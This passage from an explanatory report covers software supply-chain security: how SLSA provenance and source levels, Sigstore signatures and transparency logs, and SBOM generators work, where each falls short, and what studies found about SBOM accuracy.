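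A hostile build can falsely list any file as its output in the provenance's `subject` field. According to SLSA, this is harmless because a build could truthfully "produce" any existing file by copying it from input to output. Either way, the provenance would still name the hostile build's own source repository, so a user who expects the official repository will reject it.

### Checking the record

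Before the first check, the agency (or whoever does the checking) decides which build platforms to trust and lists each one's signing identity with a maximum level. That level can be lower than the one the platform claims. For example, an agency may trust a self-declared Level 3 platform only up to Level 2.

For examplelib 2.4.1, a careful installer would then take these steps:

1. Check the signature on the provenance, and check that the hash inside matches the downloaded file.
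2. Check the builder by looking up the signer and `builder.id` together. Google's key can vouch for Google's build service, but not for GitHub's. The lookup gives the level, and an unlisted builder gets Level 1 at most.
3. Compare the source repository, build type and external parameters with the expected values, and refuse the file if they differ or if an unfamiliar parameter appears.

The installer can also repeat the process for the package's dependencies, as far as the provenance lists them.

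Verifiers still need to check the source repository after the second step, though they may be tempted to skip this because the expected source differs for each package, while the signature and builder checks are the same for thousands. Suppose an attacker copies the examplelib repository, adds a password stealer, builds the copy on ExampleBuild and uploads the result with a stolen password. ExampleBuild works correctly and issues genuine Level 3 provenance. The signature is valid and the builder is the expected one, but the repository is wrong. An installer that checks only for valid Level 3 provenance will install the malware.

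The comparison needs expected values, and SLSA suggests three ways to get them. A checker can accept the first version it sees and raise an alarm when a later one differs, which is easy but useless if the first version was already malicious. The producer can declare the values, but SLSA then calls for some protection against an attacker changing the declaration, such as approval by a second person. Or the package's name can be the address of its source repository, as in the Go programming language.

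A registry that checks provenance at upload protects all its users, and SLSA recommends this wherever possible. This check does not protect users if someone breaks into the registry, so they have to check their own downloads to guard against that. An independent monitor can also check packages and publish its findings, but the findings do little good unless somebody acts on them.

According to SLSA, provenance "doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". Version 0.1 explained how to produce provenance but not how to verify it, which SLSA later called a large gap. If two agencies install the same Level 3 package and only one checks its provenance, the other gains nothing from the producer's work to reach Level 3.

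A *verification summary attestation* lets one organisation check the evidence for others, such as small agencies that would struggle to check everything themselves. The verifier compares the evidence with a stated policy and signs a short statement giving the result, the level and the policy. The user then checks the verifier's signature, the file's hash, the result and the level, and confirms that the summary is for the package it requested. Without that last check, an attacker could substitute a malicious package and that package's own valid summary.

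Summaries also let a vendor keep the details of its build confidential, which should appeal to government contractors. However, the agency must trust the verifier completely, since SLSA offers no protection against a malicious insider there. If a vendor issues the summary for its own product, the agency is again relying on self-attestation, although with better cryptography.

### Changes nobody reviewed

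The Source Track deals with malicious code in the official repository itself, which the Build Track lets through. Its levels build on one another:

| Source level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | The producer keeps the code in a version control system, which gives each revision a fixed identity |
| 2 | The hosting system preserves the history and issues *source provenance*, evidence of who made each change, when, and under which rules |
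| 3 | The hosting system continuously enforces the producer's own rules on protected branches, such as a requirement to pass tests |
| 4 | Two trusted people must agree to every change on those branches |

Suppose an intruder has stolen one examplelib developer's account and tries to add a password stealer. At Source Level 4, the hosting system will not accept the change until a second trusted person approves it. If the intruder gets a harmless change approved and then swaps in the malicious one, the edit cancels the approval. From Level 2 upwards, the intruder also cannot rewrite the history to hide what happened.

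An administrator's account is more dangerous, because its holder could switch off the review rule, add the code and switch the rule back on. SLSA addresses this by requiring *continuity*, which means that a rule counts only from the revision at which unbroken enforcement began. Any change made while the rule is off resets that starting point. This exposes the tampering as long as the hosting service honestly records that the rule was off, so users have to trust the host much as they trust the build platform.

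Two approvals on a change do not show that two people understood it, and SLSA does not address reviewers who approve carelessly, collude or miss a well-disguised backdoor. Its guidance on automated accounts is also inconsistent. The Source Track lets an organisation permanently exempt a trusted robot from review, while the threat analysis in the same document recommends two human reviewers even for robots' changes. A project with a single maintainer cannot meet Level 4, which probably rules out many volunteer packages.

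The build and source tracks are independent. A package can have Build Level 3 and no source level, so an agency that wants both kinds of assurance has to ask for both. Source levels do not cover revisions made before the project adopted them.

### From producer to usage

SLSA labels the threats to a piece of software from A to I, in the order they arise, and gives a known example of each. It treats dependencies and availability separately.

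| Threat | SLSA's example | Status in version 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Producer | SpySheriff, a malicious "anti-spyware" program | Excluded |
| B. Writing and reviewing code | A contractor's malicious change at SushiSwap | Partly addressed: Source Level 4 requires a second person, but not an attentive one |
| C. Source hosting | A break-in at PHP's own code server | Partly addressed: depends on the host's controls; flaws in its software are excluded |
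| D. Build parameters | The Great Suspender, not built from its claimed source | Addressed, if someone compares provenance with expectations |
| E. Build process | SolarWinds | Addressed at Build Level 3, except for insiders at the platform |
| F. Publication | An upload to Codecov with leaked credentials | Addressed; Build Level 2 also covers altered provenance |
| G. Distribution | Hostile copies of package registries | Addressed, if the user does the checking |
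| H. Choice of package | A look-alike of Browserify | Partly addressed: look-alike names are excluded |
| I. Usage | Default passwords left in place | Excluded |
| Dependencies | event-stream | Excluded for now; users can check each dependency separately |
| Availability | Mimemagic, withdrawn by its producer | Excluded |

The threats SLSA handles well, D to G, all lie between the source repository and the user's machine. This focus is sensible because tampering there leaves no trace in the source code that reviewers would check. SLSA is weaker against threats that arise when people decide what to write and what to install.

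Provenance protects against some wrong-package attacks better than others. In a *dependency confusion* attack, someone publishes a public package under the same name as an organisation's internal one and waits for a misconfigured computer to fetch it. Provenance helps because the organisation expects the package to come from its own builder, and the attacker cannot produce provenance from that builder. It helps less against look-alike names. If a programmer mistypes "examplelib" as "exampellib", the package may have valid provenance from the attacker's own repository, and the programmer has no reason to expect a different one.

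SLSA states that many of the attacks it lists "could have been prevented" by its framework. These are judgements made after the attacks, not test results, and they assume the victims would have been checking provenance.

### What no level covers

SLSA lists code quality first among its exclusions, so no level shows that developers wrote secure code. Log4j could have had the highest build and source levels in December 2021 and still contained its flaw, because the project's own volunteers had deliberately added the feature that caused it, and reviewers could easily have approved that feature.

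SLSA also doesn't cover producers who intend harm. For open-source software, it could at least force them to put malicious code in the public repository, where somebody may notice it, but it offers no solution for closed-source software. Beyond that, the specification suggests checking for a large and active user base, or for legal and reputational reasons for the producer to behave well. An agency has some legal hold over a contractor, but very little over a volunteer who maintains a package four layers down in its dependencies.

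Dependencies matter most for AI systems because they have so many. A package's SLSA level doesn't depend on the levels of its dependencies, and no single level covers a product and its dependencies together. According to SLSA, if Level 3 required every dependency to be at Level 3, developers would have to start at the far end of the supply chain, and nobody downstream could make progress until those upstream had finished. Separate ratings let everyone work at the same time and start with the riskiest parts. According to SLSA, this lesson comes from experience with other security controls at Google.

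This makes SLSA easier to adopt and its levels easier to misread. Suppose a vendor sells the agency its letter-sorting service as a Build Level 3 application, with 200 dependencies that ExampleBuild downloads and includes during the build. A verification summary could have these entries:

```
verificationResult:  PASSED
verifiedLevels:      SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_3
dependencyLevels:    SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_3:   12
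                     SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_2:   20
                     SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_1:   18
                     SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_0:  150
```

Only 12 of the 200 dependencies are at Level 3, the same level as the application. Another 150 have no level, and anyone could forge the provenance of the 18 at Level 1, so the agency has no solid evidence of where 168 of the files came from. The application would still be at Level 3 if all 200 dependencies were at Level 0, because its level shows only that ExampleBuild built it from the vendor's source without interference.

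Suppose examplelib is one of the 150, and an attacker uses a stolen password to publish a malicious version 2.4.1. ExampleBuild downloads it, packs it into the application and signs an accurate record of doing so. This breaks no isolation rule, because including examplelib was part of the build. The provenance may list the malicious file's hash, which will help investigators later, but the application's SLSA level does not change. A product is about as hard to compromise as its easiest dependency, and this attacker can choose among 150 that have no SLSA level.

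The agency could require Level 2 or higher for every dependency, but it would then have to reject or make exceptions for 168 packages. According to SLSA, some exceptions are almost always necessary because every supply chain eventually reaches something with no level, such as the compiler used to build the compiler.

The counts can mislead. If the optional `dependencyLevels` field is missing, the verifier makes no claim about dependencies, but if it is present and empty, the verifier claims there are none. The verifier works from the provenance's list of dependencies, which may have gaps, so a summary for this product might count only 60 packages. If the SBOM lists 200 components, the agency knows to ask about the other 140.

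An application's provenance may also omit packages that the service loads only when it runs. SLSA treats each of these packages as a separate product with its own threats. If the vendor ships only its own code and the agency's installer fetches examplelib from PyPI, the application's provenance need not list examplelib.

SLSA's *Dependency Track*, still a working draft, acknowledges that recursive checking "is not achievable across most of the open-source ecosystem", because most projects do not publish the evidence. Instead, the organisation using the packages would record how it let each one in. At Level 1 it would keep an inventory. At Level 2 it would bring in all packages, including transitive dependencies, through one controlled gateway that checks their hashes, and their publishers' signatures where these exist. At Level 3 it would block every other route and keep the gateway's signing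 key away from any code in the packages.

An agency that only uses software could adopt this track without waiting for volunteers to act. It is less clear whether the track would reveal malicious code. The draft's overview of the levels includes screening against a malware feed at Level 3, but its detailed requirements let the organisation choose its own checks, and an organisation that runs none can still qualify if it records that. The draft also covers only the packages used during a build, and leaves those that a service loads at run time to a later version.

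## What a Sigstore signature proves

An installer that checks provenance starts by checking the signature. Sigstore ties each signature to a login. A valid signature proves that someone who could log in under a particular name signed a particular file at a particular time. It doesn't prove that the file is safe or that users should trust the name.

### Keys that developers lose

With older signing tools such as OpenPGP, a developer creates a secret key, guards it for years and publishes the matching public key where users can find it. A developer who loses the secret key can't sign the next release. If a thief copies it, the thief can sign malware until somebody notices, and the developer then has to warn every user to stop trusting the key, often without knowing who the users are. Many developers never create a key. In *Sigstore*, the paper that introduced the system, Newman, Meyers and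 Torres-Arias (2022) called signing a promising defence with limited adoption, and set out to remove the work of looking after keys. One manager interviewed for *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) said that with Sigstore there were no long-lasting keys to protect or replace.

A *lockfile* doesn't replace signatures, although some engineers whose projects have one see no need for them. It records the hash of every dependency so that an installer can refuse a file that has changed, but the hash can't show whether the file was the right one to begin with, as Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing is for the bad days*. If the agency first installs examplelib on the day an attacker publishes a malicious 2.4.1, its lockfile will record the hash of the malicious file, and the installer will accept that file from then on.

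### One signature, step by step

Sigstore has two main services. *Fulcio* is a certificate authority, which issues certificates linking a public key to an identity. *Rekor* is a *transparency log*, a public, append-only record that makes hidden or altered entries detectable. Suppose that examplelib's release pipeline has just built version 2.4.1 on ExampleBuild, which here stands in for a service such as GitHub Actions. Signing then takes five steps:

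1. The pipeline gets an *identity token* from ExampleBuild, a short signed message that names the pipeline. A human signer would get one by logging in to a Google, Microsoft or GitHub account. The tokens follow OpenID Connect, a common standard for single sign-on.
2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys in memory. It never writes the secret key to disk or sends it to Sigstore.
3. The program sends the public key and the token to Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token, issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, and enters it in a public log of certificates.
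4. The program signs the file with the secret key and sends the file's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, which adds them to its log.
5. The program discards the secret key.

The certificate would contain something like this:

```
CERTIFICATE
Identity:    examplelib/examplelib, release.yml, tag v2.4.1
Issuer:      ExampleBuild
Public key:  04a7...19c2
Valid:       3 November 2026, 14:02 to 14:12
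```

The agency may install the file a year later, long after the certificate has expired. Its installer confirms that the signature matches the file, that Fulcio issued the certificate, and that the signature and certificate are both in the public logs. It checks the identity and issuer against the expected ones. It also needs a signed time from Rekor or a separate timestamp service to show that the signing happened within those ten minutes. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that the certificate's short lifetime is meant to make revocation unnecessary, since a stolen key soon becomes useless.

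Rekor's log is a *Merkle tree*, which makes it hard to alter secretly. Rekor hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one root hash remains. Changing any old entry would change the root. To prove that one entry is among *n*, Rekor supplies about log₂ *n* other hashes (20 for a million entries), and the installer recomputes the root from these and the entry. Rekor signs the root at intervals, and each signed root is called a *checkpoint*. Independent monitors compare checkpoints to confirm that entries have only been added and that everyone sees the same log.

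The ten-minute limit recently failed. On 3 December 2026, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed a flaw that let an attacker with one stolen identity token keep making valid signatures indefinitely. It involved Ed25519, one of the signature methods that Sigstore accepts. A verifier accepts an Ed25519 signature (*R*, *S*) if

*S·B* = *R* + *h·A*

where *B* is a fixed point on a curve, *A* is the signer's public key and *h* is a hash that depends on the message. Sigstore's software accepted the curve's zero point as a public key. With *A* equal to zero, *h·A* vanishes whatever the message, so a single signature fits every file. A timestamp covers the signature rather than the file, so a timestamp from inside the ten minutes fitted every file too. Chainguard, a security company that helps run Sigstore, reported the flaw on 22 November, and the maintainers released fixes the same day. An agency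 that checks signatures with old software may still be exposed.

### If an attacker controls one part

Newman, Meyers and Torres-Arias worked through what an attacker could do after taking over each part of the system. Sigstore's *Threat Model* publishes the results of a similar exercise:

| The attacker controls | What the attacker can do | What may expose or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| The signer's account | Sign anything that users trust this account to sign | The owner finds an unexpected entry in the log |
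| The identity provider | Sign as anyone with an account there | Each affected owner finds an unexpected entry |
| Fulcio | Issue certificates for any identity at any provider | The certificates appear in the log; Sigstore's root keys can withdraw trust from Fulcio |
| Fulcio's certificate log | Hide valid certificates, or give different users different versions of the log | Monitors compare what they see |
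| Rekor | Change times so that expired certificates look valid, or deny that a valid signature exists | Monitors may detect deleted or conflicting entries |
| The root keys | Replace every Sigstore service | Monitors may notice, but Sigstore's administrators can't recover |

The last row describes the worst case, and it is the one Sigstore protects against best. Five people at different companies and universities hold the root keys offline, and three of the five must sign before anyone can add new top-level keys.

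An attacker is much more likely to start with the first row, because stealing one developer's account is easier than breaking into Fulcio. Sigstore treats such an attacker as the real owner. Sigstore recommends that signers protect their accounts with a second factor, such as a hardware key, but OpenID Connect gives it no way to check whether they have.

The owner can still detect the theft, because the attacker can't use the stolen account without leaving a certificate and a signature in public logs. A free program, rekor-monitor, lets owners search for uses of their identity. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) stresses that an entry in the log isn't trustworthy in itself, and that the log loses much of its value if nobody monitors it. Fulcio doesn't do this monitoring for owners. Even an attentive owner learns of the theft only after the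 attacker has signed, and by then automated systems may have installed the package. If the attacker used the project's own pipeline, the entry looks like an ordinary release, and the owner has to notice that nobody planned a release that day.

*DiVerify* (Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias, 2024) proposes requiring several identity providers to vouch for the same signer, so that an attacker would have to compromise a set number of providers. It also proposes that each certificate limit what its holder may sign, because an attacker who controls the signing program can otherwise get extra files signed. The paper describes a prototype built on Sigstore. Requiring several providers would probably suit people better than pipelines, since a person can have accounts with several providers but a pipeline's identity usually exists only at the service that runs it.

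### An impostor with a valid signature

The previous section described an attacker who builds a poisoned copy of examplelib on ExampleBuild and uploads it with a stolen password. Suppose this attacker, Mallory, keeps the copy in a repository named quick-tools/examplelib and signs the result with Sigstore. The agency's installer could run these checks:

| Check | Genuine file | Mallory's file |
|---|---|---|
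| The signature matches the file | Pass | Pass |
| Fulcio issued the certificate | Pass | Pass |
| The signing took place within the ten minutes | Pass | Pass |
| Rekor has the entry | Pass | Pass |
| The signer is examplelib/examplelib, at ExampleBuild | Pass | **Fail** |

Mallory hasn't forged anything. The certificate correctly names quick-tools/examplelib, and Fulcio issued it properly. Only the last check catches the malware. Rekor-monitor won't alert examplelib's developers either, because nobody has used their identity.

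The agency therefore needs a policy that lists who may sign each package and which provider must verify their identity. The provider matters because a careless one might let a stranger register someone else's email address. Sigstore leaves this policy to its users and calls its own guarantees "useful but relatively minimal".

The expected identity is hard to specify because a pipeline's certificate names the repository, the script that ran and the branch or tag, and the tag usually changes with every release. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested a rule that raises an alert whenever the full identity changes. It raised an alert for 75.8% of the packages that had at least two pipeline signatures. The installer can ignore the branch and tag, but then it will also accept a release from a branch that an intruder created.

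If a project builds with a reusable workflow from someone else's repository, the certificate's main identity field names that repository, and a separate field names the project's own. An installer that checks only the main field would accept a package from any project that uses the same workflow, including an attacker's.

A name can also pass to a new owner. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reported in October that anyone who claimed an abandoned repository name on GitHub could publish to more than 1,500 npm packages that still trusted the name. A check that compared only names would have accepted a package published this way. GitHub says it has released fixes.

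### npm and PyPI

Both registries use these identities in two ways. The first is *trusted publishing*, in which a project registers a particular build pipeline with the registry, and the pipeline then publishes with a short-lived identity token. This controls who may upload, and the project no longer has to keep a long-lived publishing password in its pipeline, where a thief could copy it. Trusted publishing doesn't by itself give users a signed statement to check.

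npm introduced Sigstore-based provenance in 2023, and PyPI adopted its own attestations, under the PEP 740 standard, in 2024. In both cases the pipeline obtains a Fulcio certificate and signs a statement about the package. On npm this statement is build provenance, as SLSA defines it. On PyPI it is usually a *publish attestation*, which ties the file to the pipeline that published it but gives less detail about the build. Santos-Grueiro found that roughly two-fifths of the sampled packages in each registry had at least one release with an attestation of either kind. The sample favours packages with regular releases.

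Few installers check attestations by default. In 2025, neither npm's ordinary install command nor Python's pip did. Both compared hashes, which helps against damaged files and later substitutions but not against Mallory. Python's newer lockfile format can record a package's publisher, which gives an installer something to check an attestation against.

The main exception in 2026 is pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages. Since November 2025 it has offered a policy that refuses a release if its evidence is weaker than that of an earlier release of the same package, for instance if it lacks provenance that a previous version had. According to Santos-Grueiro, this policy is still optional in pnpm 12. Since version 11, pnpm has by default delayed new releases by one day, but it waives the delay if no older version fits.

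If users turn the policy on, it checks the kind of evidence, not the signer. Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers behind 15 of the 17 malicious releases the policy flagged could have passed by adding evidence. The policy also blocks some honest releases, including a security fix for the popular package semver that a maintainer published by hand. So in a default installation, Sigstore's signatures generally neither reveal nor stop anything, although anyone who investigates later can still consult them.

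The signature also doesn't record which registry delivered the file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) notes that a signed file uploaded to two registries has the same signature in both. This is mostly harmless if the file is identical, but a hostile mirror could keep offering an old version of examplelib with a known flaw, and its signature would still be valid. An agency with its own private registry also can't tell from the signature whether a package came from there or from a public one.

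McCann proposes that each registry add its own signature to every file, and that installers refuse files from the wrong registry. He counts only two of the systems he reviews, NuGet and Hex, as signing on the registry's behalf. That seems too strict, because npm also signs each release with its own key, separately from Sigstore.

### A few companies

A government that relies on public Sigstore signatures depends on a small group of mostly American companies. When the service launched in 2022, Google, Red Hat, GitHub and Chainguard committed to running it with 99.5% uptime, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year, according to *Sigstore code signing service becomes generally available*. An outage would mainly delay new signatures, since developers can ship the log's proof with the file and installers can check it offline.

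The identity providers are a bigger concern. The consultancy Improving says Sigstore's public service trusts a fixed list of them, including Google, Microsoft and GitHub Actions. Google can confirm that someone controls an email account, but not that the person still works for the ministry.

GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft and owns npm, is in an especially strong position. For many npm packages, it hosts the source code, runs the build, issues the identity token and operates the registry, so an attacker with enough control over GitHub could make all four consistent with each other. Fulcio and Rekor would still record the signature, but the developers would have to recognise it as false. A government outside the United States also has to consider that all these companies are subject to American law.

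A government can run a private copy of Sigstore for the software it builds itself. It can connect Fulcio to its own staff directory, so that employees can't sign software after they leave. It can also keep its records private. *Speranza* (2023) points out that Sigstore signers have to make their identities public, and a security agency may not want to publish who its developers are and when they release software.

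If one department runs the staff directory, Fulcio and the log for a private copy of Sigstore, an insider there could forge a signature and then hide the evidence. To detect this, another department or an outside auditor would have to monitor the log. *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) describes a self-run alternative that concentrates the risk further. It works with any identity provider but creates all the signing keys centrally, so whoever controls that service could sign as anyone.

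Even with a private copy of Sigstore, the agency still relies on the public one, because the letter-sorting service needs examplelib, whose developers sign with the public service. The agency could check that signature once, when it brings the package in, and then sign the approved file under its own identity. It would still have to trust Fulcio, Rekor and ExampleBuild for that first check.

### How long the signatures will last

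By default, Sigstore signs with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method, using the P-256 curve and the SHA-256 hash function. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes two years of work to allow alternatives, including larger curves, Ed25519 and RSA. The operator of a private copy can now choose which of these to accept. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break all of them by working out the secret key from the public one.

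This is less urgent for signatures than for secret messages. An eavesdropper can store an encrypted message today and read it once the computer exists, but nobody can use that computer to pass off a new signature as an old one if a trustworthy record shows what people had already signed. Such a record matters because software can stay in use after its signature stops being trustworthy. Trail of Bits gives the example of firmware that is used for 20 years but whose signature may be untrustworthy after 10.

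The most important key to protect is that of the log, Rekor. *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm*, a GitHub proposal by Hayden-IO, goes through the possible attacks. An attacker who recovers a developer's signing key, or even Fulcio's, still has to enter each forged signature in Rekor, where someone may find it, but one who recovers Rekor's key can forge the log's proofs and hide everything else. Hayden-IO suggested adding a second signature to each checkpoint, made with ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. If ECDSA is ever broken, users could still trust whatever the log contained before then and demand newer signatures for anything later.

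Sigstore's public service has no firm date for a full move to post-quantum signatures. Sigstore (2025) chose ML-DSA but said the public service would wait for a well-tested version in the Go programming language, while private copies could switch first. One obstacle is size. An ECDSA signature takes about 70 bytes and a mid-sized ML-DSA one takes 3,309, according to *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026), which compares three designs. Protecting only the log increases the evidence shipped with a file from about 6.5 to 16.9 kilobytes. Adding ML-DSA to every certificate raises it to 43.6 kilobytes. Signing certificates in batches keeps it to 15.1 kilobytes, but all the checking software would have to change. All three designs keep the old method for the signature on the file itself. Conner listed the timeline among the open questions. Blauzvern has since presented a broader redesign built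 around the log in *Simplicity through Transparency*.

US policy for national security systems requires quantum-resistant methods in new products from 1 January 2027. *The Post-Quantum Transition, Protocol by Protocol* (Stevens, 2026) reports that NIST's final plan deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2030.

Sigstore's cryptography may be vulnerable even before quantum computers can break it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The statement names no algorithms, so it doesn't show whether ECDSA, and therefore Sigstore, is affected. *AI models found flaws in internet cryptography, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA.

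Anthropic had separately published a quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the family that includes ML-DSA. *Post-Quantum Cryptography After Anthropic and the NSA* (Ferry, 2026) warns against confusing that work with the NSA's call two days later for a faster move to post-quantum methods. An attack on one lattice scheme does not necessarily break another, but it is a reason to keep Sigstore's methods replaceable. The project's main alternative, SLH-DSA, relies on hashes instead of lattices, but its signatures are even larger.

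Even a successful move to ML-DSA may leave governments with extra work. In March 2026, Hayden-IO (2026) proposed the smallest version, ML-DSA-44, for general use and reserved the larger ones mainly for special cases such as government requirements. An agency bound by those requirements might not be able to rely on the signatures most open-source developers produce, and would then have to add its own signature to every package it admits.

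## Experiments on whether SBOMs are complete and hard to falsify

CISA told SBOM recipients in July 2026 that they can expect the lists to be accurate. Experiments from the same year support this for some programming languages, but not for Python, the main language for machine learning. In one test, the best tool found about two-thirds of the packages in Python projects, and more than half of what it listed was wrong. An earlier study showed that a dishonest developer can make most of the tools it examined produce a false list.

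A *generator* is a tool that writes an SBOM, usually by reading the files in which developers declare their dependencies. Researchers test generators by running several on the same projects and comparing the resulting SBOMs with a list known to be correct or with one another.

### Precision and recall

Suppose the agency's letter-sorting service has 200 components, and an auditor knows all of them. An SBOM generator lists 150 components, but only 120 of those are in the service. Its *precision*, the share of its entries that are correct, is 120/150, or 80%. Its *recall*, the share of the service's components that it found, is 120/200, or 60%.

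```
precision = correct entries / all entries       = 120 / 150 = 80%
recall    = correct entries / true components   = 120 / 200 = 60%
```

Because of the 30 wrong entries, staff may waste time on alerts about software they don't have. The 80 missing components are more dangerous. If examplelib is one of them and somebody reports a flaw in it, the agency's software will find no match, and the staff will conclude they are safe.

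A generator could get perfect precision by listing a single correct component, or perfect recall by listing every package on PyPI. Some studies therefore combine the two in a score called F1, which is high only if both are high. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 69% here.

Comparing SBOM generators with each other takes less work than checking them against a verified list of the software's components, because nobody has to compile that list. But two generators that agree may both have missed the same components.

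### Two tests on Python

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, worked out which packages 100 randomly chosen Python projects depend on. They collected the packages named in each project's dependency files, added any that the code imported without declaring, and checked the details against PyPI and GitHub. Two of the researchers independently validated every entry. The resulting lists contained 660 packages, an average of 6.6 per project. The researchers then ran six SBOM generators, using the versions current in October 2024.

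| Generator | Projects scored | Precision | Recall | Correct versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gh-sbom (GitHub) | 36 | 73.84% | 58.50% | 64.30% |
| cdxgen | 98 | 29.78% | 42.96% | 15.31% |
| sbom-tool (Microsoft) | 100 | 14.50% | 24.38% | 11.07% |
| ORT | 84 | 12.01% | 16.90% | 5.95% |
| Syft | 100 | 17.69% | 12.39% | 18.00% |
| ScanCode | 100 | No matches | No matches | No matches |

GitHub's tool did best, but it relies on a GitHub feature that some projects switch off, and the researchers could score it on only 36 projects. Those projects may have been easier than the rest. ScanCode did worst. Half of its SBOMs listed only the project itself, and the other half listed only ScanCode.

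In July, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) published a larger comparison, *Beyond Compliance*. They generated SBOMs for 10,000 popular GitHub projects in ten languages, then determined the actual dependencies of 200 projects each in Python, Java and JavaScript. For Python, they installed each project in an empty environment and recorded every package installed, including transitive dependencies. For Java, they used the build tool Maven to list the full dependency tree, and for JavaScript they read the packages and exact versions from the lockfile.

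| Language | Generator | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | GitHub | 33.7% | 57.3% | 29.0% | 21.6% |
| | Microsoft | 44.4% | 66.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |
| | Trivy | 20.3% | 32.3% | 19.8% | 27.4% |
| | Syft | 13.2% | 34.1% | 13.2% | 31.0% |
| Java | GitHub | 46.8% | 38.2% | 35.9% | 53.7% |
| | Microsoft | 79.3% | 98.4% | 84.6% | 95.6% |
| | Trivy | 55.7% | 54.9% | 50.5% | 81.9% |
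| | Syft | 55.7% | 36.9% | 38.7% | 73.5% |
| JavaScript | GitHub | 88.2% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 90.4% |
| | Microsoft | 87.9% | 80.3% | 81.1% | 88.8% |
| | Trivy | 65.1% | 26.5% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| | Syft | 63.8% | 40.0% | 41.2% | 69.2% |

None of the four generators was best for every language. Microsoft's found nearly every Java component and GitHub's did well on JavaScript, but all four did poorly on Python. GitHub's F1 score for Python is lower than both its precision and its recall. This can happen only because the researchers averaged each measure over 200 projects, so GitHub's tool must often have scored well on one measure and badly on the other. It also listed more Python components than the other tools, but only a third of its entries were correct, so the length of an SBOM is not a reliable sign of its quality.

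Microsoft's tool did far better on Python in the second test than in the first. Its recall rose from 24% to 66%, and its share of correct versions from 11% to 70%. This is partly because the two teams marked differently. In the first test, 491 of the 660 packages had no stated version, and Wang and colleagues accepted only a blank for these, reasoning that nobody could verify any other answer. In the second, Bhuiyan and colleagues accepted only the exact version that the installer had fetched. Microsoft's tool fills in a version for almost every component, so it lost marks under the first rule and gained them under the second. The teams also used different projects, so the marking can't explain the whole gap.

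The second rule is closer to what an agency needs, since the agency can't tell from a blank whether a flaw affects its copy. But the installer picks versions based on what is available that day, so a fresh installation in July may differ from the service a vendor delivered in March.

### JavaScript and Rust

*Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, September 2026) tested three SBOM generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. The researchers made a fresh lockfile for each project and measured the share of the lockfile's packages that each generator listed (its recall).

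| Generator | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

The JavaScript figures are low largely because the tools and the lockfiles they are scored against count different packages. Lockfiles include *development dependencies*, which programmers use to test and build the software but the finished product doesn't need. Syft and Trivy usually leave these out. In a project called js-framework-benchmark, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the product needs and none of the 4,930 development ones, so it scored only 31% against the whole lockfile.

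An agency that wants to know whether a new flaw affects its running service may prefer Syft's shorter list. But that list leaves out development packages, and a malicious one can run on a programmer's computer or in the build pipeline and tamper with the product from there. Prado and colleagues argue that both lists are useful and that an SBOM should mark which components are used only in development.

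A reader can't easily tell whether an SBOM includes development packages. Syft leaves them out for projects that use the package manager npm, but includes them for projects that use Yarn or pnpm. Trivy is designed to leave them out, but a bug sometimes makes it remove a development package while keeping that package's own dependencies, which then appear on the list as if the product needed them directly.

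### Why the lists differ

Wang and colleagues also compared the six generators in pairs on 3,287 projects. For each pair, they divided the number of packages on both lists by the length of the longer list. The average was 7.84% for C and C++, 12.77% for Java and 10.09% for Python. These averages somewhat understate agreement among the other generators because they include ScanCode, which found very little. Syft and cdxgen, for example, agreed on 64% of Java packages.

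A year later the researchers repeated the experiment with new versions of the same tools, and agreement between them had not improved. On average, a tool's new lists matched only about half of its old ones, but the tools varied widely. For Java packages, the match was 97% for Microsoft's tool and under 15% for ORT. When the match is low, an agency that compares this year's SBOM with last year's would find it hard to notice an unexpected new component, which might be an early sign of sabotage, among hundreds of changes caused by an update to the tool.

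Much of the disagreement is about scope. Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) write in *Poking Around in the Dark* that even the official definitions of a component conflict. They read Executive Order 14028 as including the operating system's libraries and the 2021 SBOM guidance as excluding them. Generators also differ on whether to include transitive dependencies and whether to count Rust itself as a component of a Rust program.

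Missing version numbers cause more trouble in Python than elsewhere. A developer can ask for "examplelib" without specifying a version, and the installer chooses one. By default, Syft and Trivy leave such a package out of the SBOM because they would have to guess its version. GitHub's tool lists the package but omits its dependencies. A missing version number also makes vulnerability searches less precise. When Bhuiyan and colleagues searched a public database for version 77.0.3 of the packaging tool setuptools, they found two vulnerabilities. Without the version they found six, and a user would not know which applied.

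Some generators find nothing because they look for the wrong file, such as the usual "requirements.txt" when a Python project lists its dependencies in "install.txt". When Prado and colleagues tested JavaScript and Rust projects without lockfiles, Syft and Trivy wrote an empty SBOM for every one and gave no warning. Cdxgen installed the JavaScript projects to find their dependencies, but for Rust it only read the developers' declarations, and its coverage fell to 3.2%. Cdxgen also skips any folder named "examples", which accounts for a few of the packages it missed.

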